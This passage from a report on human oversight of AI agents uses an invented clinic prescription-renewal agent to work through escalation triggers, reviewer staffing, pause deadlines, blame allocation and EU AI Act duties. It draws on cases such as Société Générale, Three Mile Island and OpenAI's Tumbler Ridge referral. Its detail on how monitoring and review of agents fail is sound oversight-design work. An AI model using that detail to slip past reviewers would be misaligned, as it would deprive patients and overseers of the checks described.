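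Experiments with programmers and physicians have shown how often the first reader fails. Evidence about the other two failures comes mainly from case histories, which investigators wrote after they knew the outcome.

### Seventy-four alerts about one trader

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion through one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, who had secretly bet huge sums on the direction of share indices. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, explains that he hid the bets by entering fake trades that appeared to cancel out the risk, then deleting them before anyone had to confirm them. The inspectors found 947 of these fake trades.

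The fake trades kept setting off the bank's controls. The inspectors counted 74 alerts, meaning email exchanges in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked, and 10 had no link that the inspectors could establish. Seventy of the 74 came before January 2008, when Kerviel built the €49 billion position that caused the loss.

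Control staff rarely broke the rules. They typically asked about the anomaly, received an explanation or a corrected trade, and moved on. The procedures didn't tell them to check whether the explanation was true or to inform their superiors, so they generally did neither. Kerviel backed up some of his lies with forged emails. The market-risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, blamed them on recurring problems recording trades in the computer systems. It told Kerviel and his managers when he had exceeded a limit, and made sure the figure returned to normal.

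Some alerts did reach people with authority over Kerviel. In April and May 2007, control staff told two of his senior managers about anomalies that he had explained incoherently, and neither manager reacted. His direct manager, who started that April, had no specific knowledge of trading and trusted the traders to answer questions about their own work. In November, the derivatives exchange Eurex asked the bank about Kerviel's trading, including a two-hour purchase of 6,000 futures contracts worth nearly €1.2 billion. The department that handled the letters sent Kerviel's answers to the same direct manager for verification, and again nothing happened.

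Useful information also went to the wrong person. A monthly spreadsheet showed the cost of financing security deposits for each group of trades, and the cost for Kerviel's group was abnormally high. Only an executive five levels above Kerviel received it, and someone that senior was unlikely to study it in detail. The two managers directly above Kerviel could have recognised the problem but never got the spreadsheet.

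Accounting staff raised the alert that ended the fraud while checking how much capital the bank had to hold. Eight of Kerviel's trades with one counterparty (the other party to a trade) had produced a risk figure of €3 billion. The staff investigated, exchanged emails with Kerviel and met him. A support team had also received an alert about the counterparty that month, but had not tried to understand Kerviel's explanation.

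These findings come from a bank that was investigating its own employees. In a separate review, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers also blamed a lack of resources. It found a "mismatch" between the resources of the control functions and the amount of trading, according to the Risk.net article *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. The bank's inspectors counted only alerts about Kerviel, so the total doesn't show how many harmless alerts about other traders the same staff had to handle. If there were thousands, the staff's habit of accepting plausible answers was more reasonable than it now seems.

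Unlike Kerviel, an agent that makes an ordinary mistake isn't trying to deceive anyone. But its explanation can be just as wrong, and a clerk who asks the agent about an anomaly and accepts the answer is doing what the control staff did.

### What should trigger an escalation

Reviewers who escalate a case only when they have doubts can let errors through. The programmers who missed silent defects, for example, were usually confident in their work. Something similar may have happened at Amazon in March 2026, after several outages of its shopping site. Amazon says that in one incident an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer presumably saw nothing wrong with the advice, so a rule about escalating doubts would not have helped.

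Some triggers should therefore depend on facts that software or a clerk can check. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests considering the effect on the customer, the value at risk, uncertainty, and whether anyone can reverse the action. These criteria are sensible, but the article doesn't test them.

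Repeated queries about the same problem are another good reason to escalate. At Société Générale, the same employee raised five queries about Kerviel's "pending" trades between January and April 2007. The trades were all fake, and each query got its own answer. If a third query about the same problem had automatically gone to a superior, the case would have moved up in February, when Kerviel was only beginning to build his huge positions. His fake trades were also so varied that the alerts went to different teams, and few people saw more than a handful. A shared list of queries about each agent would make such patterns easier to see.

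The clinics could use these triggers:

- Risky action: the agent is about to do something that staff can't undo, or to renew a drug on the pharmacist's list.
- Missing evidence: the log contains no tool call that retrieved a required test.
- Contradiction: the agent's summary doesn't match the patient's record or message.
- Repetition: staff have raised three queries about the same kind of problem within a month, even if each had a good explanation.
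- Outside warning: a patient, or a pharmacist who dispenses the drug, reports a possible mistake.
- Doubt: a reviewer doesn't understand why the agent did something. The reviewer doesn't have to prove that it was wrong.

### Who should receive the case

The person who receives an escalated case has to know the subject, be available, and be willing to question whoever gave the first explanation. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misread the state of a reactor, and part of its core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in part by requiring American plants to have such a person, the shift technical advisor, who gives the shift supervisor engineering advice and helps assess accidents.

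According to *Task I.A*, the NRC's record of this change, the agency wanted enough qualified people on every shift because complex reactor disturbances place high demands on operators. A separate advisor needed a bachelor's degree or equivalent and had to meet further criteria that the NRC set after the accident. The current federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, still lists the advisor among nine groups of plant staff who need a systematic training programme.

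The NRC later let plants combine the role with that of the senior operator if that person had a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. An advisory committee had favoured this since 1982. In a letter to the NRC, it also supported a proposal to give the shift supervisor the engineering expertise, and acknowledged that this moved away from an independent advisor. Combining the roles lets the person who understands the problem also give the order. But it removes a second opinion, and a supervisor in the middle of an emergency may have little time for analysis.

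Even a separate advisor can be too busy. The NRC's *Issue 175* describes concerns that plants gave advisors other duties during emergencies, which could interfere with their advice. In an industry survey that 110 of 113 licence holders answered, 93% said they had reviewed their staffing after an NRC notice. This shows that plants took staffing seriously, but it doesn't show that advisors improved decisions. The clinics could have the same problem if the pharmacist who answers escalations also serves patients at the counter, since both jobs may be busiest at the same time.

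European rules on algorithmic trading, where software decides when to buy and sell, cover a situation closer to that of a non-expert reviewer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm's compliance staff, who check that it follows the rules, to have at least a general understanding of its trading algorithms and to be in continuous contact with people who have detailed technical knowledge. At all times, they must either be able to use the "kill functionality", which immediately cancels the firm's unexecuted orders, or be able to reach someone who can.

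The regulation also addresses the problem of asking only the trader by requiring both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor the algorithm in real time. The independent monitor must not report to the trader. The European Commission also requires firms to test their contact procedures outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. These legal requirements are not evidence that the arrangement works, and Société Générale's staff mostly followed their procedures. But the clinics could easily copy the contact test by calling the on-call pharmacist on a Saturday evening and recording how long an answer takes.

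Seniority is a weaker qualification than knowledge of the system. After Amazon's outages in March, Fortune (2026) reported that a senior vice president had written about requiring more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the shopping site in internal documents seen by CNBC. But a senior engineer who doesn't know a service may be no better at judging a change to it than the engineer who made it.

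In the March incident, a person acted on an AI tool's advice, whereas an earlier incident at Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025, involved a coding agent that could act by itself. According to The Stack, Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions and introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, but did not specify who counts as a peer. A deployer that adopts such a rule should specify who can review or what reviewers need to know.

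### When the reviewers can't act

A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen after people notice a warning, though it concerns a chatbot, ChatGPT, rather than an agent. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose user had described gun violence. Employees reviewed the account, and the company banned it without telling the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

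O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the threshold. The company's leaders decided not to alert the authorities.

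British Columbia's September 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended contacting the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). If that is true, the staff who recognised the danger lacked the authority to act on it. The leaders' decision could still have been reasonable given what they knew. A referral also might not have prevented the shooting, because the police had already visited the shooter's home several times and had once temporarily removed firearms.

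O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since begun using mental health and behavioural experts to help assess difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company can refer a case. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, the minister replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments.

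A deployer can avoid part of this problem by letting some people pause and others take the more serious step. The clinics' clerk can put a renewal on hold but can't change the treatment. A clerk's mistake then usually delays a renewal by a few hours, so the clinics can let clerks act on weak evidence. Calling the police or stopping a patient's drug needs stronger evidence and a more qualified person. If that person rejects the warning, the reviewer should be able to take it to one other named person who doesn't report to the first.

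### Deadlines and default pauses

The trading rules require real-time alerts to appear within five seconds, but staff only have to respond "in a timely manner". The clinics need specific deadlines for staff responses, which they can work out from how long they have before a mistake does harm.

In renewal 4417, the agent left the dose unchanged for a patient whose kidney function had fallen, and sent the prescription to the pharmacy at 10:42. If a clerk notices the problem at 11:00, the pharmacist has two hours to answer, judging the case takes ten minutes, and cancelling the prescription takes five, the cancellation could come as late as 13:15. That would be too late for a patient who collects the tablets at noon.

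But the clerk can cancel the prescription at 11:05 without knowing whether the dose is safe. The pharmacist then has until that evening to decide about the old tablets, and until Thursday, when the patient runs out, to arrange the new ones. Cancelling helps far more than having a slightly faster pharmacist would. It would have been even better if the agent had held the renewal before sending it.

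Pausing isn't always safe, because a patient may run out of a drug. Let *q* be the chance that an escalated case is a real error, *H* the harm the error would do before someone answers, and *D* the cost of the delay. A pause makes sense when

*q* × *H* > *D*

In the earlier two-stage example, about 15 of 512 flagged renewals contained an error, so *q* is about 3%. If a wrong dose would do $5,000 of harm and a delay costs $20 in phone calls and inconvenience, the clinics should pause the renewal, because the expected harm of 3% of $5,000, or $150, exceeds $20. But if the patient takes the last tablet tonight and stopping suddenly is dangerous, *D*, the cost of delay, could be thousands of dollars. A physician then needs to see the case within hours, and might approve a few days' supply while the clinics sort out the dose.

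The clinics might set the following deadlines. They are invented, and a real clinic would need its own clinicians to set them.

| Situation | What happens at once | Who must answer, and when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has not sent the renewal, and a required test is missing | The agent holds this renewal and continues with others | Pharmacist, by the end of the next working day | A second pharmacist takes over, and the hold stays |
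| The prescription is at the pharmacy, and the patient has not collected it | The clerk cancels it | Pharmacist, by the end of the day | The duty physician takes over, and the cancellation stands |
| The patient will run out of a drug within two days | The hold stays for now | Physician, within two hours | A second physician takes over |
| The patient may already have taken a dangerous dose | The clerk calls the pharmacist and the physician | Either one, within 15 minutes | The clerk follows the clinics' emergency procedure |
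| Staff have confirmed three errors of the same kind in a week | The agent stops all renewals of that type | Pharmacist and engineer, within an hour | The type stays paused, and staff renew by hand |

The last row borrows from the trading rules, which require a system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. The rules also require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Similarly, pausing an agent shouldn't leave a change half finished. The agent should finish or undo the step before it stops, or alert someone immediately if it can't.

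Every escalation also needs a backup. If the pharmacist and the backup each answer in time in 90% of cases, and their absences are unrelated, at least one will answer in time in 99% of cases. The figure will be lower if both take the same holidays. Deadlines add up, so if the first pharmacist, the second pharmacist and the physician each have two hours to answer, a case can wait six hours for a decision.

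### Who closes the case

At Société Générale, control staff often closed an alert once the anomaly disappeared. Kerviel could remove the anomaly by cancelling or changing the trade, which left its cause unexplained. In July 2007, control staff asked his trading assistant a question. The assistant worked in a separate department and was supposed to provide a first check on Kerviel, but he asked Kerviel and passed on his explanation unchanged. The inspectors suspected collusion but left that question to the courts. Even if the assistant was honest, control staff would have received Kerviel's account from what looked like an independent source.

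If a clerk asks the agent to correct a renewal, it may produce a clean record without anyone learning why the first one was wrong. So the pharmacist should settle the patient's dose after checking the laboratory's own record, and the engineer should find out why the agent got it wrong and search for other patients with the same problem. The handover note should stay with the case until both have finished.

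OpenAI's ban shows why closing a case requires looking beyond the original alert. The company had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but it missed the shooter's second ChatGPT account. OpenAI discovered that account only after the shooter's name became public.

Releasing a paused case should also be a narrow decision. Under the trading rules, a firm may override its controls and submit a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, temporarily and for a specific trade. Risk management must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it. Similarly, a pharmacist who approves one renewal despite an old kidney test should not switch off the rule for everyone else. The clerk who raised the case should hear the outcome, to learn from it and to see that speaking up had an effect.

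### False alarms and missed cases

The clinics could catch more errors by telling clerks to escalate more, but each extra case takes time. The 512 flagged renewals need about 85 hours a month at ten minutes each, or 53% of a full-time pharmacist's 160 hours. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory estimates the average wait before the pharmacist starts on a case:

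wait = *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *t* is the average time per case and *u* is the share of the pharmacist's time that cases take up. When *u* is 53%, the average wait during working hours is about 11 minutes. At 864 cases a month, *u* is 90% and the average wait is 90 minutes, so a 69% increase in cases makes the average wait eight times as long. At 960 cases, the pharmacist has no spare time and the backlog keeps growing. A deadline that was met during a quiet pilot can therefore be missed soon after the agent takes on more work.

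Suppose the clerks become more cautious and flag 40% of real errors instead of 30%, but also 15% of correct renewals instead of 5%. The pharmacists then receive five more errors a month, along with 995 more correct renewals. Reading these extra cases takes about 167 hours and costs $10,000 at $60 an hour. If the pharmacists confirm 90% of the errors, each additional error caught costs about $2,200, which is cheap for preventing a hospital stay but expensive if the error would only have delayed a refill.

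Human review can already account for much of an agent's running cost. For one banking customer-service agent, human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost, according to a McKinsey figure cited in the Business Times article. A company that sells software for agents has some interest in drawing attention to that cost, but the clinics' numbers raise the same concern.

False alarms can also hurt the people they concern. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, OpenAI argued that unnecessary referrals could distress a young person and their family when police show up unannounced. The same article reports that the company used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 in a single quarter, more than 25 times the earlier rate. But OpenAI gave no baseline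 for comparison, and the number of referrals alone doesn't show how many were justified or how many dangerous users the company still misses.

The trading rules require firms to review their market-manipulation detection systems at least once a year, including how well those systems limit false alarms and missed cases. The clinics can count false alarms from the pharmacist's decisions. To estimate missed cases, they have to read some renewals that nobody escalated.

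If a trigger produces too many false alarms, a more specific one often works better than telling staff to escalate less. Suppose five of the 50 monthly errors are renewals that rely on old kidney tests. The panel's 12-month rule would send all five to the pharmacist and require four hours of reading a month. More cautious clerks would also escalate five more errors, but this would require 167 hours of reading.

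## Deciding who is responsible when review fails

Suppose nobody spots the problem with renewal 4417, and the patient takes the old dose for three weeks and ends up in hospital. Suppose also that the clinics required a person's approval, and the log shows that a clerk clicked "approve" a minute before the prescription went out.

The clerk's name is the only human name in the log, so anyone looking for a culprit will probably start with the clerk. But other people's decisions led up to the clerk's click. The provider designed a screen that showed the words "recent laboratory results reviewed" but not the results. The clinics' owners allowed the agent to renew kidney-dependent drugs. The operations manager staffed the review with clerks and gave them two minutes per renewal.

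The provider, the owners, the manager and the clerk each have an excuse that is true but incomplete. The provider told its customers to have qualified staff check the output. The owners left staffing to the manager, who trusted the provider's statement that the agent checks laboratory results. The clerk correctly compared the name, drug and dose with the record, as instructed. Each relied on someone else to provide a safeguard, without being required to check whether it worked.

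Companies can make this worse by how they present agents. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions. That makes the user responsible for the result, while the company decides how much the user can see. Passi and Singh would instead hold builders responsible for whether people can inspect and steer the agent's work, and deployers for whether those people have the time, authority and resources to do it.

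### How the nearest person gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology.

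One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The operators made serious mistakes, including shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed "human error" in their headlines, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the designers or managers.

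The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, is closer to the situation of someone reviewing an agent. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly a plane that they normally just monitored. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up on this model and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. But American news reports focused on the pilots.

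Elish points out that the certification rules made blaming the pilot almost inevitable. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If an accident happens during the handover, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. An agent that asks for approval before each risky action puts its reviewer in the same position. Once the reviewer has clicked "approve", the provider can claim that the agent worked as designed.

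Elish chose these few famous accidents to illustrate an idea, and they don't show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. Elish also studies press coverage and public opinion, mostly American, and leaves legal liability aside. Operators are sometimes at fault, too. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a person, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, but the safety driver was also looking down, possibly at a video.

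Elish's counterexample to operators getting the blame is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. The blame went to the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who had no way to see the fault. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months looking for the cause. Elish expects operators to be blamed mainly right after a highly publicised accident. The clinics could therefore decide in advance not to discipline anyone until someone has read the log, the agent's permissions and the staffing plan.

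### How human review can excuse a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions a computer makes alone, some insist that people keep discretion to override the computer, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't provide the protection these policies assume, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice and, when they do override it, often make the decision worse.

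If that is right, the rules reassure the public that a flawed system is safe because a person checks it, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, even though its leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief himself had put its error rate at 96%.

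*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how oversight can become an excuse. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, a judge's freedom to ignore it doesn't make it accurate. In Green's view, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

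Green argues that governments should have to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. Laypeople would test the arrangement first, followed by the professionals who will use it, and the public or an elected body would approve the result. Until then, Green would assume the oversight is ineffective, but doesn't conclude that governments should remove the human.

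This is a sensible burden of proof, but Green's view of reviewers is probably too pessimistic for the cases in this report. Much of the evidence concerns algorithms that predict people's behaviour, and a judge or social worker may have no better way to predict it. A pharmacist who sees an old dose next to a new kidney result is much better placed to catch the error. Green also cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The argument applies best to a reviewer like the clerk, who signs but can't recognise the error.

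### The case for naming someone

If no one is assigned to check the dose, everyone can assume someone else has. A named person has a reason to check it, and to object when the work is impossible. An injured patient also needs someone to hold to account, because an agent can't apologise, lose a licence or pay for treatment. Elish partly agrees, calling it reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines can't answer to society in the same way.

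But holding someone responsible improves review only if that person can do something about the errors. Suppose the clinics tell clerks they will be held personally responsible for every wrong renewal. The clerks will read more slowly and may catch a few more mismatched names, but they still won't recognise an outdated dose. They may also protect themselves by flagging everything unfamiliar, which sends the pharmacist hundreds of correct renewals.

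Now suppose the clinics make the operations manager responsible for the staffing. Unlike the clerk, the manager can pay a pharmacist about $2,000 a month to read the riskiest tenth of the renewals. An old idea in the economics of accident law is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which here is rarely the person who clicks.

The patient needs someone to hold to account, and that can be the clinics rather than the clerk. The clinics can compensate the patient first and argue with the provider afterwards about who should bear the cost. This is much fairer than expecting a sick person to find out which of several organisations chose a setting.

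### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit. The duties below that are specific to high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most such uses, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

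The date now depends on where the AI is used. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028.

The amended wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Three of the Act's articles matter most to reviewers.

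Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the log must also show who verified each match. The article doesn't require other systems to log who reviewed an output, but a deployer should record this anyway, along with what the reviewer saw on the screen, since it is hard to judge an approval fairly without that information.

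Article 14 is about design. The provider has to build and supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt

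The first two mostly require system expertise, and the last two depend on authority and good controls. Interpreting the output correctly could require domain expertise, because a person can't interpret "500 mg twice a day" without knowing what the drug does to failing kidneys. Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest protection on the list. In the Commission's experiment, recruiters and lenders who knew that an AI system could discriminate still let it influence them.

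Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. If the system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, the deployer must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

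Article 26 places these duties on the organisation that deploys the agent, so an employee who reviews the agent's work, such as the clerk, has none. A deployer that breaks the article risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a group of clinics with a turnover of €10 million would risk a fine of up to €300,000. Holding the organisation responsible partly answers Elish's objection, but an employer can still blame the clerk, and a fine doesn't compensate the patient.

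### The logs may be gone, and the agent may be exempt

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Six months is short for the clinics. In the example, the agent renewed the drug for six months, so a patient could still be taking the last tablets when the log is deleted. The Therac-25 overdoses took almost two years to become public. A deployer should also find out who controls the logs, because it may have none to keep if they exist only on the provider's servers.

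If the clinics were in the EU, their agent might not be high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, but a private clinic's renewals don't obviously fit. The agent would be more likely to qualify as high-risk under the rules on medical devices. According to a recital in the EU's amending regulation, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs assessment by an outside body. If the agent qualified under those rules, the later date of August 2028 would apply.

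Even then, two exceptions may apply. A system that was on the market before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission can also limit some of the provider's duties, including those in Articles 12 and 14, where the rules for medical devices already give equal protection, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify those cases. It cannot limit Article 26 this way, so the deployer would still have to find competent reviewers.

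### When human involvement counts

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This raises the question of how much a person must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated.

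In the main guidance, which Green quotes, an EU working party of data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office agreed in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape the rule because a human has rubber-stamped it. Reviewers need the competence and authority to override the system, and must weigh its recommendation alongside all other relevant information. A clerk who has full authority to reject doses but can't judge them would struggle to meet that standard.

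The guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the system as a warning sign. This is reasonable when the system is poor but can mislead when it is good. If 50 of the clinics' 10,000 monthly renewals are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all renewals and someone who never looked would approve 100%, so their approval rates would hardly differ. A target for overrides would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct renewals.

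### Which rules ask for domain expertise

The table compares these rules with others that have already come up in this report.

| Rule | What it requires of the people who check | Does it require domain expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support their knowledge of AI, with no guaranteed level | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Necessary competence, training, authority and support | Only if "necessary competence" includes it |
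| Guidance on GDPR Article 22 | Competence and authority to override, using all relevant information | Only if "competence" includes it |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | A general understanding of the algorithms, and continuous contact with technical experts | No, it concerns system expertise |
| US rules on research ethics boards | At least one scientist, and enough expertise to judge the research | Yes |
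| US rules on separate nuclear shift advisors | A degree or equivalent, and further criteria | Yes |

Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support its development, and the article explicitly says they don't have to guarantee any particular level for anyone. This duty already applies, and it covers AI systems in general, but training in AI doesn't necessarily give a clerk the subject knowledge a review may require, such as how kidneys work.

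The rules that clearly require domain expertise each cover a single field, such as the requirement for a scientist on a board that judges research. The AI Act covers exams, loans, job applications and border control, so it can hardly list a qualification for each. Its general standard, "necessary competence", is reasonable. The most natural reading is that this includes the knowledge a person needs to recognise the system's serious errors, but a deployer that wants cheap reviewers will prefer a narrower reading. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

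The Act offers a way to make the standard more specific. The provider must describe the human oversight measures in its instructions, and the deployer must take steps to follow those instructions. If the provider writes that a pharmacist must approve every kidney-dependent renewal, "necessary competence" has a clear meaning. A provider may hesitate to be this specific because it makes the product more expensive to use. Or it may demand that "a qualified clinician must verify all outputs", which nobody will do for 10,000 renewals a month and which mainly protects the provider in court. A useful instruction states who must check what and roughly how long it takes.

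### The Post Office scandal

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows the harm that can result when people are held responsible for a computer's records. In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu, in branches run by subpostmasters, local operators who are not usually accountants or programmers. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, a Press Association report from October 2026, describes how the faulty software made money appear to be missing from their branches. About 1,000 people faced wrongful prosecution. Some went to prison or lost everything they had, and some killed themselves.

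The Post Office Horizon Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), a summary of the first part of the official findings, notes that some people had to answer for small sums because of the Post Office's false figures, while others went to prison. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, called the ordeal "disastrous".

Horizon was ordinary software, and the subpostmasters were its users, not its appointed reviewers, but they had a problem that a blamed reviewer may also have. A subpostmaster could count the cash in the branch, but the count couldn't show why the computer's total was different. To prove the software wrong, subpostmasters would have needed records of how it had processed the transactions and someone able to interpret them. The organisation accusing them also used the system and had an interest in its being right.

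Holding the people at the top responsible has taken much longer. The first volume of the inquiry's report deals with the suffering and the compensation, and five more will cover the system's history and the decisions people made about it. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote in July that these volumes were still "some months away", partly because everyone facing criticism must first get a chance to respond. That procedure is fair, unlike the treatment the subpostmasters received. The public has paid for much of the damage. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that more than 14,000 people had received over £1.7 billion by the end of September 2026.

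A deployer can protect its reviewers from a smaller version of this. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure the right to incident records and an independent review. The contract with the provider should therefore let the clinics export complete logs without asking permission. If the clinics accuse a clerk of approving a dangerous renewal, the clerk should get copies of the log and of the screen as it looked at the time, and help from someone who understands both the agent and the medicine. That person shouldn't work for the provider or report to the manager who staffed the review.

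The approval button should also specify what the reviewer has checked. A single "approve" button implies that the clerk vouches for everything. The clerk's button might instead read "name, drug and current dose match the record", with a separate one for the pharmacist that reads "dose suitable for this patient". If a drug needs the pharmacist's approval, the agent shouldn't be able to send the prescription without it.

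### Who holds each duty at the clinics

The table below divides responsibility for the prescription agent. The people and times are invented, and real clinics would have to adapt them to local law. In practice, each role should have a named person and a deputy for absences.

| Duty | Who holds it | Knowledge | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant results, with dates, and disclose known faults | Provider's product manager | How the agent fails, with a pharmacist's advice on what to show | Before launch and before every major change | Delay a release |
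| Decide which drugs the agent may renew | Review panel, including the pharmacist | The drugs, the agent's test results and the limits of those tests | A meeting for each new type of drug, after reading logs | Refuse, set conditions or pause |
| Staff the review | Operations manager | Which errors matter and who can recognise them | A monthly check of hours needed against hours available | Hire reviewers, or reduce the agent's work |
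| Fund the review | Clinics' owners | What the manager has asked for, and the risk of refusing | Each budget, and whenever the agent's work grows | Spend money or withdraw the agent |
| Check that the patient, drug and dose match the record | Clerk | The records system and how to read the log | Two minutes each, so at most 30 an hour | Hold or cancel a renewal |
| Check doses of kidney-dependent drugs | Pharmacist | How each drug's dose depends on kidney function | About 33 hours a month for 1,000 renewals | Hold a renewal until satisfied |
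| Change a patient's treatment | Physician | The patient's history and why they take the drug | Two hours to respond if the patient is about to run out | Change, stop or replace the drug |
| Preserve the evidence | Independent engineer | Where the logs are and what they leave out | The same day as an incident, with routine storage for several years | Copy logs without the provider's consent |
| Report serious harm and suspend the agent | Operations manager, with a physician's opinion | What counts as serious harm, and whom to inform | Immediately | Suspend the agent without the owners' approval |
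| Compensate the patient | Clinics' owners | What happened, from someone independent | As soon as the main facts are clear | Pay first and claim from the provider later |

Assigning someone a duty is fair only if they have everything in that row. If the pharmacist has the knowledge and the power but only ten hours a month, 700 of the 1,000 kidney-dependent renewals have no reviewer. The clinics should provide the extra hours or have the agent set those 700 aside, rather than hold the pharmacist responsible for reviews there is no time to do.

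In the hospital case, the clerk was responsible for matching the record and did that correctly. Checking the dose was a pharmacist's job. If the manager never arranged for one to look, the manager is responsible. If the manager asked for the money to do so and the owners refused but kept the agent running, the owners are responsible. In either case, the provider shares the responsibility if its screen hid a result that would have exposed the problem.

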